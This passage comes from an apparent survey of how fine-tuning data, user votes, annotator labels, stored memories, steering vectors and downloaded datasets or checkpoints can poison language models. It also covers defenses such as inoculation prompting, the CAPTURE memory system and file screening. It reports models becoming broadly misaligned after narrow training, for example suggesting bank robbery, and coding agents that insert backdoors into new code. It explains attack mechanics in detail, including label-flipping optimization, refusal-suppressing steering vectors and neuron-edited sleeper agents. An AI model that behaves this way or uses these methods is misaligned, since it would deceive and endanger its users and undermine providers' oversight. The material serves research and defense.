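### The case for ordinary generalization

In August 2026, Li, Dai and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argued that the effect needs no special explanation. Training on anything affects similar prompts most, and in their view this is simply another example. They measured how far a prompt $x$ lies from the training data as

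$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\big(h(x),\, \mu\big)$$

where $h(x)$ is the original model's activations on the prompt and $\mu$ is its average activations on the training prompts. The distance is zero when the two point in the same direction. It requires no fine-tuning, so anyone with access to the model's activations can calculate it in advance.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six open models on insecure code or bad advice, in 12 combinations, and asked them 822 questions from public chatbot conversations. The closer a question was to the training data, the more harmful the answer tended to be. The average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, compared with −0.07 before training. This result makes prediction look easier than it is, because the researchers averaged the questions in groups of up to 20 and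 reported the layer that worked best. A forecast for a single question would be much less reliable. They also found that activations before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterward.

A correlation with distance doesn't rule out a persona, because a toxic character could simply become more active on questions that resemble the training data. Other experiments by Li and colleagues separate the two accounts better. One compared fine-tuning with two ways of giving a model an evil persona through the prompt. These are averages over four models:

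| Source of the misbehavior | Harm score, 0 to 100 | Correlation with distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| An instruction to be evil | 49.9 | −0.08 |
| Eight evil demonstrations in the prompt | 17.5 | +0.43 |

If fine-tuning simply switched the model to an evil character, the first row should look like the other two. The correlations for the evil instruction ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across individual models, which makes the comparison less clear-cut, but fine-tuning gave a strong negative correlation in all four models.

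Another experiment tested whether different kinds of bad data produce the same internal change. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 percent of the time. Removing its own direction of misalignment from its activations lowered the rate to 1.3 percent, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 percent. Misalignment was also 52.5 percent lower on average when the training data presented the same content as code instead of advice.

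These results are evidence against the idea that bad training data always activates a single evil persona. But they don't account for the OpenAI experiments, in which changing one feature caused or suppressed misalignment in models trained on several kinds of data. Distance also predicts where a model will misbehave but not how. It doesn't explain why GPT-4o, after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money, rather than just giving poor financial advice. Most plausibly, training strengthens features the model already has, to a degree that depends on the data and the prompt.

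No experiment has tested the accounts against each other on the same models and data, so Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, consider the question still open. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets and separately measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, flattery and hostility to humans. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviors had increased, so the overall rate is a poor guide to the character a model has acquired.

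### Which bad examples do the damage

The experiments so far treated all the bad examples in a file as equals. In September 2026, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, estimated how much each one contributed. Their main measure was

$$I_m = -\nabla\phi(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(\theta^*, z_m)$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the weights after training, $\phi$ measures how strongly the model tends toward misaligned answers, and $\ell$ is the loss on example $z_m$. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the total loss and corrects for the weights moving more easily in some directions than others. A high $I_m$ means that counting $z_m$ more heavily in training would make the model more misaligned.

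They checked the estimates by removing examples and retraining. OLMo 3 7B, trained on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, gave misaligned answers about 45 percent of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples hardly changed that rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40 percent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent. Each figure is an average of 12 training runs, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

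Training on only the least influential examples still caused misalignment, but less than training on the others did, so in the full file they seem to have diluted the stronger examples. A filter that removes only some of the bad advice could therefore make the model worse.

A random 5 percent of the file, about 295 examples, caused slightly more misalignment than the whole file. The misalignment rate ranged from 20 to 60 percent depending on which 5 percent the researchers chose. One percent, or 59 examples, had little effect unless the researchers repeated the examples to keep the number of updates the same. When repeated, the most influential 59 restored most of the misalignment, while the least influential 59 caused almost none. These files contained only bad advice, so the numbers don't apply to a few bad examples in an honest customer's file.

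It's hard to tell by reading which examples matter. The influential ones tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but selecting examples for those qualities worked less well than using the formula. Estimates from one model were usually less effective on another, and for career and education advice, the rankings for some pairs of models ran in opposite directions. An attacker who can't see the target model's weights would have to rank examples with a stand-in model and accept a weaker effect.

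### Requesting the habit during training

A simple defense is to ask for the unwanted behavior during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) begin every training example with an instruction that requests the trait they don't want the model to learn, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. In one demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts told the model to speak Spanish, it learned to use capitals but went on answering in English.

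The likely reason is that the instruction already makes Spanish answers probable, so training on them changes the model little, while capital letters are still unexpected. This may also explain why insecure code caused no misalignment when users had asked for it.

A single sentence telling the model it was malicious greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the rate in GPT-4.1 mini fell from about 20 to 3 percent. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic has used the method in training its own models and reported a 75 to 90 percent reduction in misalignment that came from cheating on programming tasks.

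The method can also weaken a backdoor. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 insecure programs with a trigger and 6,000 secure ones without it. They made the trigger largely ineffective by adding an instruction during training that said the model was malicious only when the prompt contained an unusual token, without naming the trigger. An instruction that mentioned malice but no trigger worked much less well, so the provider has to guess roughly what kind of attack it faces. It might think of malice, but probably not of examples that make a model behave as if it were in the 19th century. Wichers and colleagues, who developed the same method separately in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that instructions that bring out a trait more strongly before training are better at keeping the model from learning it.

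A more serious problem is that the model may learn the trait anyway and connect it to the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment with an instruction about playing unexpected characters in front of every training example. Seven of the ten resulting models then gave his name in at most 1 percent of answers, even when the question used the unusual format. With the training instruction back in the prompt, the rate was close to 100 percent, compared with 31 percent without inoculation. Instructions that resembled it, or even said the opposite, could also bring the persona back. With one such instruction, some models never showed the persona and others showed it 90 percent of the time. A differently worded inoculation worked better, and only very similar instructions undid it.

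Mixing in harmless data hid misalignment in much the same way. When a fifth of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary chat, GPT-4o looked almost perfectly aligned. But when the prompt asked it to format its answers like code, 22.3 percent of the answers were misaligned. Training on 10,000 harmless chats afterward worked much better, leaving 0.41 percent of answers misaligned with the same formatting request.

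Riché and colleagues tried to avoid this by replacing the instruction with an adapter. They trained one adapter on the unwanted trait alone, kept it fixed while a second adapter learned the customer's task, and then discarded the first. The simplest version left fewer and weaker accidental triggers than an instruction did, though the model learned less of what it was supposed to. The method also works for traits that no prompt can bring out, but the provider still has to know which trait to train into the first adapter.

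### Aiming for a particular character

Refusals are an easy target for an attacker because almost any model has them and many kinds of data weaken them. Giving a model a chosen character is harder, because the attacker needs to know which trait a set of examples will produce and how far that trait will spread.

How far a trait spreads is fairly predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five open models on answers that were either unsafe or flattering, always on one subject, and tested them on others. The two rates followed a simple rule:

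$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

$p_{\text{trained}}$ is the share of answers that show the trait on the training data's subject, and $p_{\text{other}}$ is the share on another subject. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and stretches out rates near 0 and 100 percent. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the pair of subjects. If $\alpha$ were −1 and $\beta$ were 0.5, for example, a rate of 50 percent on the trained subject would correspond to 16 percent on the other, and 84 percent would correspond to 31 percent.

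The line relating how much of a trait a model learned to how far the trait spread was much the same for models of different sizes and makers. A line fitted to four models typically explained 94 percent of the variation in the fifth for flattery and 67 percent for unsafe advice. Smaller adapters and other common ways of restraining training mostly reduced the spread only by making the model learn less of the trait. Changing only the last three layers did limit the spread of unsafe advice, but it made no difference for flattery, which appeared on other subjects about as often as on the trained one. Someone trying to make a model flatter users can therefore expect a more reliable result than someone trying to make it give unsafe advice.

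But the line only works for a trait that someone has already measured. An attacker can't use it to predict that old bird names will produce a 19th-century character, or which of the behaviors measured by Domingues and colleagues a new dataset will increase. For now, the attacker has to train a model and look at the result. A malicious customer can do that as often as the budget allows and keep the version that worked. Someone who plants examples in another person's file usually gets one attempt, on a model they may never see, with settings and other examples they don't control.

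## Feedback, memories and datasets supplied by other people, 2025 to 2026

Much of the material that adapts a model comes from people other than the customer, although a stranger can't normally add examples to the file that a customer uploads. Providers train models on votes from the public, assistants save notes from web pages and documents, and developers download data and finished models that strangers have published. An outsider can use any of these to carry out a planted-data attack, or something close to it, against an honest user or customer.

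| Route | Who has to be fooled | How much material had an effect | How long the effect lasts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on a shared model's answers | The provider that trains on the votes | About 100 votes, for answers to multiple-choice questions | Until the provider retrains or replaces the model | Experiments |
| Stored memories | The assistant that saves the note, and often a user who clicks or pastes something | One statement | Until the note expires or the user deletes it | Experiments and real attempts |
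| Shared steering data | The person who downloads it | Small changes to 40 short texts | As long as the operator uses the resulting vector | Experiments |
| Shared datasets and models | The developer who downloads them | Dozens to about 1,000 examples, or a direct edit of a few neurons | Possibly through later training | Experiments |

### Votes that change a shared model

Many chat services let users give an answer a thumbs up or down, and some providers use these votes for preference tuning. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that a model tuned this way is not fully protected from a single voter, even though other people's votes far outnumber that voter's and the voter can only judge answers the model has written.

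Their attacker writes prompts that lead the model to give either a true statement or a chosen false one, each about half the time, and votes for the false one. The attacker can't vote for the false statement if the model never makes it, and voting has almost no effect if the model always makes it, because training barely changes an answer the model is already almost certain to give. GPT-5 made the false statement in 43 percent of 150 attempts, so this prompting step also works on a strong commercial model, but the researchers didn't train GPT-5.

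They did most of their training on Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights. They used KTO, a form of preference tuning that works with single votes instead of pairs of answers. Its loss for an answer $y$ to a request $x$ is

$$1 - \sigma\big(f\beta\,[\,r(x,y) - z_0(x)\,]\big), \qquad r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $f$ is 1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down, and $z_0$ measures how far the model's answers to that request differ overall from the original model's. The other symbols mean the same as in direct preference optimization (DPO). Training makes an answer more likely than under the original model after a thumbs up, and less likely after a thumbs down. A thumbs up for a false statement counts as much as any other vote.

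The main experiments used 2,000 examples, of which 10 percent were poisoned. In one experiment, the false statements described an animal that doesn't exist. The researchers then asked the model to choose between a false description and the correct answer that there is no such animal.

| How the poison reached the training data | Share of questions on which the model chose the false answer |
|---|---|
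| No poison | 5% |
| Votes alone | 51% |
| Votes alone, with the test question included in the attacker's prompts | 65% |
| Direct access to the training data | 97% |

The 97 percent figure is an upper bound, because the researchers wrote the false answers directly into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do. The results for votes alone are also less dramatic than they look, because a model guessing between two options would score 50 percent. The votes reduced the model's confidence in the right answer more than they taught it the false one.

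Open questions showed this more clearly. When the researchers asked what the animal was, direct access produced the false claim 93 percent of the time. With votes alone, the model reverted to what it had learned earlier, even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the false claim appeared in 16 percent of answers.

Insecure code was an easier target. With the usual 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote code with the intended security flaw in 60 percent of its answers to open programming requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model already knew how to write such code, so the votes only had to make it more likely to do so. If so, votes might also make a model favor a real bank more easily than they could introduce a fictional one.

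The attacks did not noticeably damage the model's general ability. On a short version of the MMLU exam, it scored 63.2 percent before training, 62.9 percent after the attack with direct access, and around 60 percent when the attacker could only vote. A provider that checks an updated model with ordinary tests would therefore see nothing unusual.

Adding honest votes was a weak defense, as the earlier work on the number of poisoned examples would predict. In a test with false financial news, which again used questions with two options, 100 poisoned examples were enough for a statistically significant effect. The model still chose the false headline 73 percent of the time when the researchers added 10,000 ordinary examples, compared with 34 percent without any poison.

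The attack may depend on the training method more than Hillel and colleagues acknowledge. When they repeated the animal experiment with DPO, they reported an effect of 11 percent on multiple-choice questions and 5 percent on open ones. This is much weaker than the effect with KTO, though they call the results comparable. They also created the voting records themselves and trained only open models, so the experiments don't show whether one user could change a commercial service.

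### Annotators who swap labels

Annotators paid by a provider to compare answers have a similar kind of influence. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) studied annotators who can swap the labels "better" and "worse" but can't change the answers. The researchers started with an existing attack that swaps 5 percent of the labels to make a model write longer answers, then looked for a smaller set of swaps with the same effect.

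Their theory assumes that the provider first trains a reward model, which scores each answer by a weighted sum of $n$ features. Let $\theta_O$ be the honest labels on $N$ comparisons, $\theta_A$ the labels after the original attack, and $\zeta$ the changes the attacker makes instead. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\zeta}\; \lVert\zeta\rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi\zeta = \Phi(\theta_A - \theta_O), \qquad -\theta_O \le \zeta \le 1 - \theta_O$$

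Each column of the matrix $\Phi$ holds the differences in features between the two answers in one comparison. The first condition requires the new swaps to have the same total effect on the features as the old ones, and the second keeps every label between 0 and 1. The first condition gives only $n$ equations for $N$ unknowns. When there are many more comparisons than features, many different sets of swaps train the same reward model, and the attacker can pick the one that takes the least effort.

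In tests with DPO on 160,800 comparisons, this reduced the number of swaps by 20 to 30 percent. The models still wrote longer answers than models trained on unaltered data, though the effect was usually smaller than with the original attack. The reduction was 8 to 13 percent on a dataset of 73,907 comparisons and zero on one of 3,820, where the models had more features than there were training comparisons.

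One dishonest annotator probably couldn't carry out this attack. Even with the reduction, the attack on the largest dataset took at least 5,500 swapped labels, and the method assumes that the attacker can see everyone else's labels. A company that supplies all the annotations would be in a better position to do it. The researchers also tried only to make answers longer, which is a much simpler change than implanting a false belief or a backdoor.

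### Memories planted by advertisers

Poisoning stored memories takes far less material, because a single sentence can influence every later conversation in which the assistant uses it. In 2026 Microsoft reported that its researchers had examined links to AI assistants found in email traffic over 60 days and identified 50 different attempts by 31 companies to plant promotional notes in assistants' memories.

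The links typically sat behind a button that offered to summarize a page. Clicking it opened the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, which combined the request for a summary with an instruction to save a lasting note in the company's favor. All the companies were real businesses, including some in health and finance and one that sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools whose makers advertise them as a way to get recommended by AI, much as the makers of older tools promised higher search rankings.

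Microsoft counted attempts and doesn't say how many assistants gave biased recommendations as a result. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some behavior reported earlier. Still, these are ordinary companies trying to change what other people's assistants recommend, much like the earlier example of a letter that praises a bank.

A user can delete such a note, but may be unlikely to notice it. Zannettou found that ChatGPT saves most of its notes without the user asking, so one more unfamiliar entry wouldn't stand out.

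*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes a related case involving a text file rather than a saved memory. The file turned up in a Downloads folder and contained instructions meant to make Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, install a malicious package. It did not change the model's weights and could have an effect only if the agent read it.

### Telling a change of mind from tampering

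An assistant that never updated its notes would be safe from planted ones, but it would soon be out of date. Suppose it has noted that a user likes detailed explanations, and weeks later it reads that she wants short ones. She may have changed her mind, wanted short answers only for meetings, or been sarcastic, or someone else may have written the sentence.

Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, prove that simple rules can't fully solve this problem. Two obvious clues are how long ago something last confirmed the old preference and which channel the new claim came through, such as the user's own messages or a web page. Any rule that relies only on these clues satisfies

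$$P(\text{accept a planted claim}) + P(\text{reject a genuine change}) \;\ge\; 1 - \delta$$

against the most capable attacker allowed. Here $\delta$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how different planted and genuine claims still look on those two clues after the attacker has imitated genuine ones as closely as possible. If the imitation is perfect, $\delta$ is zero. A rule that accepts only 10 percent of planted claims must then reject at least 90 percent of genuine changes.

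The CAPTURE system, published in September 2026, therefore also uses the history of the conversation, and it can ask the user. It works as follows:

1. A small language model extracts any new preference from a message or document. It records where the claim came from, whether it applies generally or only to one subject, and whether it sounds lasting or temporary.
2. A second network compares the claim with a running summary of the user's history. It chooses among six actions: keep the old preference, add a new one, limit the old one to certain situations, replace it, put the new claim in quarantine, or ask the user. It asks when no action is clearly the most probable, with a budget of about one question per twelve interactions.
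3. The system stores accepted preferences in a lasting, a situational or a temporary layer. These fade at base rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 per day. At those rates, a lasting preference keeps 87 percent of its strength after two weeks, a situational one keeps 25 percent, and a temporary one keeps almost nothing.
4. A claim in quarantine can't influence any answers. If nothing confirms it within about two weeks, the system deletes it.

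The researchers tested this on 480 simulated conversations with 96 simulated users. They counted a poisoning attempt as successful only if it affected the assistant's answer. For the adapted attacks in the table, an attacker with a copy of CAPTURE's weights generated 32 paraphrases of a claim and picked the one most likely to get through.

| Method | Successful poisoning | Successful poisoning, adapted attacks | Genuine changes followed | Jokes, typos and similar remarks wrongly saved |
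|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the most recent information | 51.6% | Not tested | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Accept only the user's own channel | 20.0% | 22.1% | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| A simpler network trained on the same labels | 15.9% | 27.9% | 82.1% | 12.4% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 24.7% | 83.5% | 8.9% |

CAPTURE has the best balance, but most of its advantage comes from having labeled examples to learn from, since the simpler network does nearly as well. Against adapted attacks, CAPTURE is not measurably safer than accepting only the user's own channel, because the 2.6-point difference could easily be due to chance. It does follow more of the genuine changes.

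The channel rule works well against claims hidden in outside documents, letting through 4.8 percent compared with CAPTURE's 7.0 percent. It does badly when the user pastes in a passage the attacker wrote, because the passage then arrives as the user's own message. In those cases, the channel rule let through 43.6 percent of attacks, while CAPTURE let through 17.5 percent, or 38.1 percent after the attacker adapted. The links Microsoft found exploit the same weakness, since the request they open in the assistant looks like something the user typed. Hossain and colleagues didn't test CAPTURE on such links.

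Attacks by outside testers also succeeded more often than the researchers' own. Twelve testers wrote 240 attacks without seeing the researchers' templates, and 18.3 percent succeeded. The system adds about 0.6 seconds to each turn, which users might accept. Language models wrote the main conversations, which is the weakest part of the evidence. Forty people used an assistant for two to three weeks, but the researchers inserted the attacks into the users' histories afterward.

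### Preferences that can't lower the safety limit

Some planted notes may slip through, so CAPTURE also restricts what a preference can do. For each reply it generates several candidate answers and chooses

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y}\;\big(\alpha\, r_p(y) - \beta\, r_s(y)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_s(y) \le \tau$$

Here $r_p$ estimates how well an answer suits the user, $r_s$ estimates how dangerous it is, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each. The limit $\tau$ stays fixed whatever the memory contains. If every candidate exceeds the limit, the system refuses. A false note that the user welcomes dangerous instructions can raise $r_p$, but it can't make an answer above the limit acceptable.

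In tests that set a user's preferences against safety, 8.0 percent of attacks succeeded with the limit in place, compared with 9.8 percent for an assistant with no memory. Removing the limit tripled the success rate, but the assistant also followed 4 percentage points more of the genuine changes.

A safety limit can't do much about advertising. Recommending one bank over another isn't the kind of danger a safety classifier measures, so the answer would probably score well below $\tau$. To defend against the kind of memory poisoning that people have attempted in practice, the assistant has to stop the note from being saved or rely on the user to find it.

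### Steering data with a hidden direction

People also share steering vectors, the activation vectors described earlier. Popular software for running open models can load a downloaded vector with a single option, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, hosts ready-made ones. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether someone who publishes the texts used to make a vector could use them to undermine refusals.

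To make a vector for answering in Spanish, for example, they took 20 requests that asked for Spanish and the same 20 requests without that instruction. The vector is the difference between the average activations on the two groups:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i^+) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i^-)$$

Here $N$ is 20, $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are the two versions of a request, and $h$ gives the model's activations at the chosen layer. Similarly, subtracting the average activation on harmful requests from the average on harmless ones gives a direction $r$ that suppresses refusals when an operator adds it to the activations.

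A Spanish vector $v$ computed from unaltered texts is almost unrelated to $r$, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10. The attack turns $v$ toward $r$ by replacing words in the 40 texts, mostly with near-synonyms, and none of the texts has to mention anything harmful. Each replacement moves an average only slightly, but the movements add up. Changing about 120 tokens, or 4 to 6 percent of the text, raised the cosine similarity to between 0.22 and 0.59.

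The researchers tried four styles (Spanish, French, lowercase and bold text) on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. With the poisoned vectors, the models complied with 20 to 55 percent of harmful requests, 19 to 51 percentage points more than with clean vectors. The poisoned vectors still produced the promised style about as well as the clean ones. A user who downloaded the Spanish vector and tried it on a few ordinary questions would get good Spanish and have no reason to suspect the vector.

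A user who checked the vector by recomputing it from the published texts would get the same poisoned vector, because the texts themselves are poisoned. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for harmful or tampered texts. It flagged all 128 openly harmful requests in a control group and none of the 320 clean texts, but only 17 of the 960 poisoned ones (about 2 percent).

A geometric defense worked much better. It removes the part of the vector that points along the refusal direction:

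$$v_{\text{safe}} = v - (v\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. On average, this closed about 82 percent of the gap in attack success between the poisoned and clean vectors. In the case with the highest attack success rate, the cosine similarity was 0.48, so removing that part still leaves 88 percent of the vector's length. That helps explain why the style survived. Unlike Safe LoRA, which can keep harmful movement along the directions it projects onto, this defense removes movement along the refusal direction altogether.

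The researchers also let the attacker adapt to a defender who rejects any vector too similar to $r$. With the similarity capped at 0.10, the attack kept only 3 percent of its gain. They tried this on only one combination of model and style, but the result is encouraging because few defenses in this field are tested against an adapted attack.

The attacker needs the model's weights, and the defender has to know which direction to remove. Anyone with a set of harmful and harmless requests can estimate the direction for refusals. There is no equally obvious direction for favoring a particular bank, and the study didn't try to plant such a preference. A style vector computed from a person's own letters would be harder to attack than a downloaded one, because the attacker would have to alter the letters.

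### Datasets that train coding agents

Poisoned data can do more damage when the model acts on its own. A coding agent writes and runs programs, so a backdoor can lead directly to an attack on the user's computer. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues reported for Microsoft in November 2026 that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can both cause remote code execution, where an attacker runs their own code on someone else's machine.

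The attacker here has to fool the developer who downloads the material. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes the most direct version, in which an attacker adds examples to an open dataset, each pairing a harmless-looking trigger with a malicious action. Developers also let agents work on live websites and train cheaper models on records of that work. Someone who controls one of those websites could influence the training data without contributing to any dataset.

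Planting a backdoor in an agent can take many poisoned examples. Pallakonda and colleagues needed at least 750. An attacker could hide that many in a large public dataset, but not in one person's small file.

Some coding agents also adapt without changing their weights. They rewrite their own tools and instructions, then keep the versions that score best on a set of test tasks. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports attempts to corrupt such agents by poisoning the tasks. In the first version, neither of the two models developed a tool that added a backdoor to new code by default. In a second version, one model did so in one of two runs, and the best-scoring agent put the backdoor into 12 of 30 new programs.

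A subtler kind of poisoning in the same paper gave the agents a habit of loading data files in a permissive way, even on tasks where the safe method would have worked. This resembles the insecure code in Hillel's experiment. In both cases, the model only had to become more likely to do something it could already do.

### Tampered checkpoints

A developer who starts from a downloaded checkpoint also inherits any backdoor it contains. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which backdoors in agents survived further fine-tuning on trustworthy data. In other experiments it cites, training against the bad behavior may have taught models to recognize the trigger better instead of removing the backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues, however, found that preference tuning on clean data nearly eliminated a backdoor, so persistence depends on the attack and the later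 training. A developer shouldn't rely on 20 honest letters to remove a backdoor.

An attacker who can edit the checkpoint doesn't need any poisoned examples. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units in a network, can turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent, which behaves normally until a trigger appears. Advanced AI agents can find the edits by looking for unusual weights. According to 송's Korean news report *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code found most of the edits, and nobody had observed the technique in real use.

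Backdoors that come from training are harder to find this way, because training spreads small changes over many weights. Ordinary tests are little help either, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). In February 2026 the company introduced a scanner that works without advance knowledge of the trigger. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026). Backdoors may be harder to detect when their output varies with the task, as an agent's actions usually do.

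Attackers already use the channels through which developers get AI tools. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* reports that on October 29, 2026, a tampered version of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor. The attack altered ordinary software, which is simpler and more predictable than training a backdoor into a model.

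## What providers can check, limit or withdraw

A provider that runs the fine-tuning has more chances to catch poisoned data than a developer who downloads someone else's model. The provider receives the training file, holds both the original and the fine-tuned model, delivers every answer, and decides who may use the service. It can add a safeguard at each of these points, but researchers have found ways around all of them. Most of their tests used OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

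### Screening the uploaded file

The easiest check is to scan every example with software before training and reject a file with forbidden content. However, ordinary moderation tools are designed to detect text that is harmful in itself. Yoon and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on the data from five attacks built entirely from harmless text, including their own ten preference pairs, and it flagged nothing.

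Language models did better when the researchers told them to look for hidden intent. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, reviewed every example ten times. They flagged 98 to 100 percent of the examples from two of the attacks and 62 to 100 percent from a third. They flagged none of the examples from the fourth, a much weaker attack. Only Claude Opus 4.7 flagged any of Yoon's own pairs, and it flagged 8 percent of them. The comparison included no unpoisoned files, so it's unclear how many false alarms these models would raise.

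OpenAI also seems to screen for more than harmful text. It consistently blocked one of the five attacks on the three GPT-4.1 models, but not on GPT-4o. That attack used a pattern known from earlier research, and Yoon and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had learned to recognize it. But recognizing old attacks doesn't help much against new ones, and OpenAI accepted Yoon's own pairs for all four models.

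*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2025) found that judging examples one at a time can't reliably prevent misuse, because examples that look harmless individually can together teach harmful behavior. In February 2026, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues) reported that some poison survived every data-level defense tested, although audits of the finished model sometimes revealed it. That November, *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) described an interpretability method that identified the hidden trait in the *Phantom Transfer* datasets without the trait being specified in advance.

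Testing a suspicious batch of examples separately can also give false reassurance. Clarke and colleagues found poisoned examples that had almost no effect until combined with clean ones, so the provider has to test the whole file.

The stranger's letter in praise of a bank would pass all of these checks, since praising a bank breaks no rule. The customer is better able to notice it, because she knows which letters she wrote. If the file has only 20 letters, the provider could show it to her and ask her to confirm each one. That would be impractical with thousands of examples, and it can't stop a customer who chose the harmful data herself.

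### Predicting what the data will teach

A provider could also try to work out what a file would teach a model before training on it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this for preference data. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network OpenAI used to find the toxic persona in GPT-4o, to measure which features are active in the preferred and rejected answers. It tests each feature for a statistically significant difference between the two and shows the user the ones that stand out. The user can then decide which ones the model should learn.

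The method starts from a standard result about preference tuning. Suppose training looks for a model that earns a high reward $r$ without moving far from the original model $\pi_0$. The best solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away. If the reward is a sum of separate scores, one for each concept $i$ that an answer $y$ might express, this becomes

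$$\log \pi^*(y\mid x) = \log \pi_0(y\mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log c_i(x,y) + K(x)$$

$c_i$ measures how clearly the answer expresses the concept, and $K(x)$ is the same for every answer to a request. Each concept that distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones adds a term, even if nobody meant to reward it. If preferred answers happen to be more flattering, training will also reward flattery.

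To keep the model from learning an unwanted concept $u$, the provider can subtract an estimate $s_u$ of how strongly an answer expresses it:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s_u(x,y)$$

With a suitable $\lambda$, this cancels the concept's term. The sum relies on the concepts being statistically independent, but real concepts often overlap, so removing one may weaken another that the customer wants.

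Bhalla and colleagues poisoned two datasets so that Llama 3.1 8B would learn traits such as formality or overconfidence. They altered the answers to 5 percent of the prompts in a fine-tuning dataset and added poisoned pairs for 5 percent of the prompts in a preference dataset. Changing the reward, steering the activations during training, and using inoculation prompts each substantially reduced the traits. Removing individual tokens was less reliable for traits that spread through a whole answer.

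The researchers knew which traits they had planted, so this is better evidence that a provider can block a known trait than that it can discover an unknown one. The search for features did reveal a problem in Dolci, a widely used public preference dataset. Models were worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) after preference tuning on Dolci than before.

A file of ten pairs provides much less evidence for such a search. A feature unrelated to the labels has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being stronger in the preferred answer in all ten pairs. If the software examined 10,000 unrelated features, about ten on average would look perfectly consistent by chance. The software could easily detect that Yoon's pairs teach the model to refuse less, but it would find the same in an honest customer's file.

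### Removing or restraining unusual examples

With a large dataset, providers can also discard the examples that don't fit the rest. Removing the most unusual 1 percent of 10,000 examples does little harm, even if most of those removed are not poisoned. In a file of ten, removing even one example discards 10 percent of the data.

It's also harder to tell what is unusual in a small file. A common rule flags any measurement more than three standard deviations from the average. But if a file has $n$ examples, none of them can be further from the average than

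$$\frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

standard deviations. For ten examples the limit is 2.85, so the rule can never flag anything. An extreme example pulls the average toward itself and also increases the standard deviation, which hides how extreme it is. A looser rule could flag something, but in a personal file the odd example may be the customer's only letter of condolence, and the one from which the model has most to learn.

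A provider could instead keep every example and limit how much each can change the model. Differential privacy does this in a strict form. Its original purpose was to stop the results of an analysis from revealing whether any one person's record was included. In its simplest version, a training method satisfies

$$P(\text{model} \in S \mid D) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\text{model} \in S \mid D')$$

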